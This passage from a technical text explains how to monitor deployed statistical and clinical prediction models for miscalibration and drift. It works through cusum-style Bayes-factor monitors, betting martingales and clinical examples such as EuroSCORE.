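where $K$ is the expected squared distance between the two sets of probabilities before the data and $K^*$ is the same expectation afterwards. This penalises a split between similar stages and rewards one between very different stages. In the prison simulation, it reduced the number of data sets with misplaced high-risk prisoners from 39 to 29. However, the prior for a graph then depends on which other graph it is compared with, an inconsistency that Collazo and Smith accept as minor.

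The analyst can also avoid choosing a single grouping. In *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling*, Strong and Smith average over many high-scoring graphs and look for features they share. If half of the weight goes to graphs that separate the high/high families and half to graphs that do not, the analyst can report that the data have not settled whether to separate them. There are far too many graphs to score them all, so the method has to sample them. The analyst also no longer has one graph to show to the people who will use the forecasts.

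## Deciding what a signal means and what to do

A signal shows that the outcomes fit the forecasts badly, but several faults can produce the same signal. The monitor's path over time is usually the best clue to the cause. It helps to plot both the *excess penalty* (the running total minus its expected value under the forecasts) and the gap between the model's total and a reference forecaster's.

### Causes and the patterns they leave

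| Cause | Usual pattern | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | Large early penalties that fade if the model learns | Compare with the same model under a weak standard prior |
| Wrong structure | Steady growth, even with learning | Score a model with a different structure on the same cases |
| Changed process | A flat line, then a sudden bend | Score the cases before and after the bend separately, and find out what happened at that time |
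| Recording error | One jump, with a flat line on either side | Look up the original record |
| Chance | A rise that stops when new cases arrive | Restart the monitor at zero on new cases |

A structural fault may show up only in the gap between the model and the reference forecaster. For example, every Z stayed at zero when the model was missing the arrow between infection and fever.

Different causes can produce the same pattern in the plot. If the patients changed after the expert gained their experience but before the first case, the plot looks the same as if the expert had been wrong all along. A persistent recording fault bends the line in the same way as a change in the process. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples in which new procedures for measuring the inputs made a model miscalibrated.

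A single jump can also come from a rare event, since an outcome correctly given a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the penalty when it occurs. The checker should also look up some records with ordinary penalties, because correcting only the errors that raised the penalty would make the model look better than it is.

### How learning can hide a slow change

Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients a year and the complication rate rises by one percentage point a year, from 10 percent to 20 percent after ten years. One copy of the model is refitted every year to the previous year's patients, so its forecast is always one point too low. A frozen copy keeps forecasting 10 percent. If the complication counts match the true rates exactly, the refitted copy's calibration statistic is 1.27 after ten years, although the rate has doubled. The frozen copy's statistic passes 1.96 in the fourth year and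 ends at 8.2.

The refitted copy passes because its forecasts are nearly right. That may satisfy someone who only wants usable forecasts, but the hospital would want to know that complications have doubled. Comparing the two copies helps narrow down the cause.

| Learning copy | Frozen copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | No signal | No fault large enough to detect |
| No signal | Signal | The starting numbers were wrong or the process changed, and learning has kept up |
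| Signal | Signal | Learning is too slow, or the structure is wrong |
| Signal | No signal | The model is learning from noise or from bad records |

A signal from a copy of the model frozen before the first case could mean that the prior was wrong or that something changed later. Freezing a second copy after the model has learned from, say, the first 200 cases helps distinguish the two. By then the data have largely corrected the prior, so a later signal from the second copy points to a change.

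Katz (2026), in *Learning Debt and Cost-Sensitive Bayesian Retraining*, uses the reverse arrangement. The deployed model stays frozen while a shadow copy keeps learning. Katz calls the divergence between their posterior distributions *learning debt* and uses it to help decide when to retrain. The divergence can grow even if nothing has changed, because the shadow copy becomes more certain as data accumulate. If both posteriors are normal with the same mean but the shadow copy's variance is a tenth as large, the divergence of the shadow copy from the deployed model is 0.70.

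### Monitors that adapt to the change

Some monitors also learn from new data, and they can stop detecting a change for the same reason. A common design ranks each new value among all the values so far and bets that the ranks will be uneven. Suppose there are 100 old values, and after a change every new value is higher than all of them. The first new value ranks at the top. After 100 new values, the next can fall anywhere in the top half. After 900, it can fall anywhere in the top 90 percent, so the ranks are almost as even as they would be without a change.

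*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies this design to the probability integral transform and warns that the signal must come before it erodes. The monitor looks for changes in calibration, so it does not flag forecasts that have been equally bad from the start. Because the alarm always comes after the change, sometimes long after, the monitor then estimates when the change began. For every possible starting point, it calculates how strongly the ranks since then favour an uneven distribution over an even one, and picks the point with the strongest evidence.

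*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) avoids the erosion by ranking every new value against a fixed reference set. The method needs a margin for error in that set. With 1,000 reference values and 95 percent confidence, the simplest version of the margin is 0.043, so the gambler profits only if the average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs from 0.5 by more than 0.043.

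A long quiet period before a change delays detection further, because a gambler who bets during that period tends to lose money and must then win it back. An earlier version of the fixed-reference monitor typically took about nine times as long to detect a change that came after 4,000 ordinary values. Liu and colleagues set aside part of the initial capital for a new gambler at every step, and their monitor detected changes two to five times faster after quiet periods of 4,000 to 8,000 values.

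Farran divides the capital in a similar way, but the gambler who starts at step 1,000 gets only about a millionth of it and must multiply that share by a factor of 20 million to raise an alarm at a threshold of 20. Starting with so small a share adds 13.8 to the evidence needed, measured on the penalty scale. Liu and colleagues use a division that adds about half as much, and they prove that some delay of this kind is unavoidable if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay limited.

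### The West–Harrison monitor

West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, described a scheme that detects a fault in a time series model and then adjusts the model automatically. Oakley (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models*, applies it to patients recovering from heart surgery, using their hourly urine output to watch for kidney failure.

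The scheme compares the routine forecast $p_0$ with a more diffuse alternative $p_1$, which has the same centre but gives more probability to large errors. The Bayes factor at step $t$ is

$$H_t = \frac{p_0(y_t)}{p_1(y_t)},$$

so a small value counts against the routine model. Multiplying the factors over all steps would let past success hide a new failure. As Oakley points out, ten steps with a factor of 2 give a product of 1,024, and the eleventh outcome would have to be 1,024 times as probable under the alternative to cancel it. The monitor therefore uses

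$$L_t = H_t \min(1, L_{t-1}), \qquad L_0 = 1.$$

The monitor discards the evidence up to the previous step if that evidence favours the routine model, and otherwise carries it forward. $L_t$ is the smallest product of Bayes factors over any run of consecutive steps ending at $t$. The *run length* is the number of steps in that product, which grows by 1 if $L_{t-1}$ is below 1 and otherwise returns to 1. Oakley's monitor signals when $L_t$ falls below $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135.

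The quantity $-\ln L_t$ is the amount by which the routine model's recent total penalty exceeds the alternative's, and the monitor signals when this amount exceeds 2. Statisticians in quality control use the same kind of running sum, called a *cusum*. Harrison and Veerapen (1994) set out the connection in *A bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums*.

### Five steps with numbers

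Let $e$ be the forecast error divided by the forecast standard deviation. If the routine forecast is normal and the alternative has $k$ times its standard deviation, then

$$H = k\exp\left[-\frac{e^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right)\right].$$

The table uses $k = 3$.

| Step | Error $e$ | $H$ | $L$ | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 2 |
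| 4 | 2.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 4 |

At step 2, the monitor discards the good result from step 1, so $L$ is 0.60 × 1. Step 3 favours the routine model, but not by enough to bring $L$ back above 1. The signal comes at step 5, and the run length of 4 suggests that the trouble began at step 2. No error reached 2.64, the size needed to cause a signal on its own. The product of all five Bayes factors is 0.32, so a monitor that kept the evidence from step 1 would not have signalled.

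To catch slow changes, Oakley adds a second rule that signals if $L$ stays below 1 for three steps in a row. Here that rule would have signalled at step 4.

All five errors are positive, which suggests that the level has risen. An alternative centred on errors of +2 would have signalled at step 3, but large negative errors would then have counted as strong support for the routine model. The wider alternative detects errors in both directions, but it cannot detect forecasts that are too cautious, because small errors always count as evidence for the routine model.

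The conclusion also depends on how wide the alternative is. For an error of 2, $H$ is 0.45 with $k = 2$ and 1.38 with $k = 10$, so the same outcome counts against the routine model under the narrower alternative and for it under the wider one. Billio, Casarin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix–variate Models* that this can happen with West's original version, which widens the distribution of the model's parameters. They suggest taking the smallest Bayes factor over a range of widths, averaging over the range, or choosing the width to give a stated false-alarm rate and power.

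The scheme does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The reciprocal of $L$ is the capital of a gambler who bets on the alternative, but this capital is topped up to 1 after every losing run, which breaks the rule that the gambler never adds money. With $k = 3$ and correct normal forecasts, 0.8 percent of outcomes trigger a signal on their own. For a patient monitored hourly, that is about one such signal every five days.

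### Outlier or lasting change?

When one extreme outcome triggers the signal, nobody can tell at that step whether it is an isolated outlier or the start of a change. The scheme allows for both:

1. If $H_t$ alone is below the threshold, leave the outcome out of the update and increase the model's uncertainty about its parameters.
2. If $L_t$ is below the threshold because of several outcomes, or the run length is too long, keep the outcomes and increase the uncertainty.
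3. After either intervention, reset $L$ to 1.

The extra uncertainty gives the next few outcomes more weight in determining whether the estimate moves. Oakley controls it with a *discount factor*, which divides the variance of the current estimate before the next forecast. The factor for the level is normally 0.9 and drops to 0.12 after a signal. Suppose the estimated level is 10 with variance 1, the outcomes vary around the level with variance 4, and the next outcome is 16. The estimate moves to 11.3 with a factor of 0.9 and to 14.1 with a factor of 0.12. If the next outcome is close to 10 instead, the estimate barely moves under either factor. The lower factor also makes the forecasts wider for the next few steps.

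Oakley tested the scheme on past records of 2,389 patients, forecasting whether they would have very low urine output for six hours in a row. Among the 1,947 patients still in intensive care after 12 hours, the model predicted 82 cases and 61 occurred. After 36 hours it predicted 44, and 51 occurred. The data could not fully separate kidney damage from the normal drop in urine output after surgery. Treatment could also make a correct warning look false, if doctors gave a drug that restored the patient's urine output.

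### Revising the model and testing the revision

Once the records are in order, it is best to change one part of the model and recompute the whole comparison. In the network for infection and fever, for example, correcting one table removed both signals.

Improvement on the old cases is not a fair test of a revised forecast, because those cases prompted the revision. Suppose a forecast of 0.20 is correct, but by chance 28 of 100 patients have the event. Z is 2.0, and the checker raises the forecast to 0.28. This change lowers the penalty by 1.84 on those 100 patients but raises it by 1.70 on the next 100, of whom 20 have the event.

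A fair test holds the revised model fixed and scores it against the old one on later cases only. The test starts with a capital of 1 at the first new case and uses the revised model's probabilities to bet at odds set by the old model. If the true rate is 0.28, the capital takes about 163 patients to reach 20. If the monitor prompts another revision during the test, the test has to start again.

Small revisions often work best. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, every updating strategy did better than leaving the model unchanged, but re-estimating the whole model never did better than *recalibration*, which adjusts the overall level of the forecasts and sometimes their spread. Full re-estimation often needed far more data to do equally well.

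However, updating can do harm when nothing has changed. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations with a constant event rate in which the updated models were less well calibrated than the model left alone. When the event rate drifted, the error in the overall level of the untouched model's predictions grew at each prediction time. These results favour waiting for evidence of a change before updating, or at least keeping an untouched copy for comparison.

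Estimating from a larger set of recent data is more precise but slower to reflect a change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the latest 2,000 patients for a COVID-19 survival model. For an event with a true rate of 5 percent, 2,000 patients give an estimate with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 200 patients. But if the rate has just changed, most of the 2,000 patients date from before the change.

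Some changes don't require revising the model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore tests whether a model's running loss has risen too far above a benchmark from conditions where the model worked satisfactorily. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025) look for changes in the forecast errors, so their method works even when the model is too complex to inspect.

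### Clinical predictors followed for a decade

EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011.

| | Average predicted risk | Observed mortality | Observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
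| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.37 |

The forecasts were already too high at the start, and the gap widened because mortality fell while predicted risk rose. The fall in mortality fits the usual explanation that surgery and care improved. Predicted risk rose either because surgeons operated on sicker patients or because hospitals recorded risk factors more fully, and these averages are not enough to tell which. If the patients were sicker, care improved by even more than the fall in mortality suggests.

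The same article describes models that predict kidney injury in hospital. Davis and colleagues built them from US Veterans Affairs records for 2003, using methods that included logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and followed them until 2012. All the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Their ability to rank patients by risk stayed fairly stable, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed the overestimation.

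Over the same period, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent. The patients also became older, more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, and their use of various drugs increased. Because all of this changed at once, we cannot tell from the overall drift whether similar patients had become less likely to have an injury or whether the models handled the new mix of patients badly. Comparing forecasts with outcomes year by year within groups of similar patients would help distinguish these explanations.

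*Emerging algorithmic bias* describes random forests trained on surgical cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. The team tracked the original models, unchanged, from 2014 to 2023 alongside versions that it updated when monitoring detected a problem. The monitoring and updates covered the whole patient population, so results from other groups could hide a fault in one group.

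### Separating new kinds of cases from new relationships

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for deployed machine-learning models that is designed to identify the cause of a signal. It uses two *test martingales*, the betting monitors described earlier. The main one ranks each new prediction error among earlier errors. The other uses only the inputs, such as a patient's age and test results.

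When the input monitor detects a change, the main monitor weights the earlier cases so that they resemble the new ones. If the new patients are younger, for example, earlier errors on young patients count for more. A harmless change in the mix of patients should then raise no alarm. If the main monitor still signals, *WATCH* attributes the alarm to new inputs that differ too much from the earlier ones. If only the main monitor signals, the paper attributes the alarm to a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

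The team first tested a harmless change in the inputs, using medical spending data. Each run had 3,000 new cases, with the change coming after the 500th, and the team averaged the results over 200 runs. The unweighted monitor raised unnecessary alarms, while the weighted one adapted to the change and avoided them.

The team then changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes in three data sets and compared *WATCH* with a test that tracks how often outcomes fall outside the model's prediction intervals. Both had a false-alarm limit of 1 percent. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm.

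| Data | *WATCH* | Tracking the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 536.6 |
| Bicycle hire | 190.0 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 |

The unweighted betting monitor was just as fast, with a delay of 114.8 cases on the medical data, so the speed did not come from the weighting. The benefit of the weights was that they avoided unnecessary alarms.

An alarm is better evidence that something has changed than of what has changed. The main monitor tests two assumptions together, that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same and that the weights are correct, so an alarm may mean that either is false. If a hospital starts to receive older patients just as a new infection changes their risk, both monitors may signal, and *WATCH* would attribute the change to the inputs alone. The lack of a signal from the input monitor is also weak evidence against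 a small change in inputs. Prinster and colleagues introduced the changes artificially into existing data and left trials in real settings, such as hospitals, to future work.
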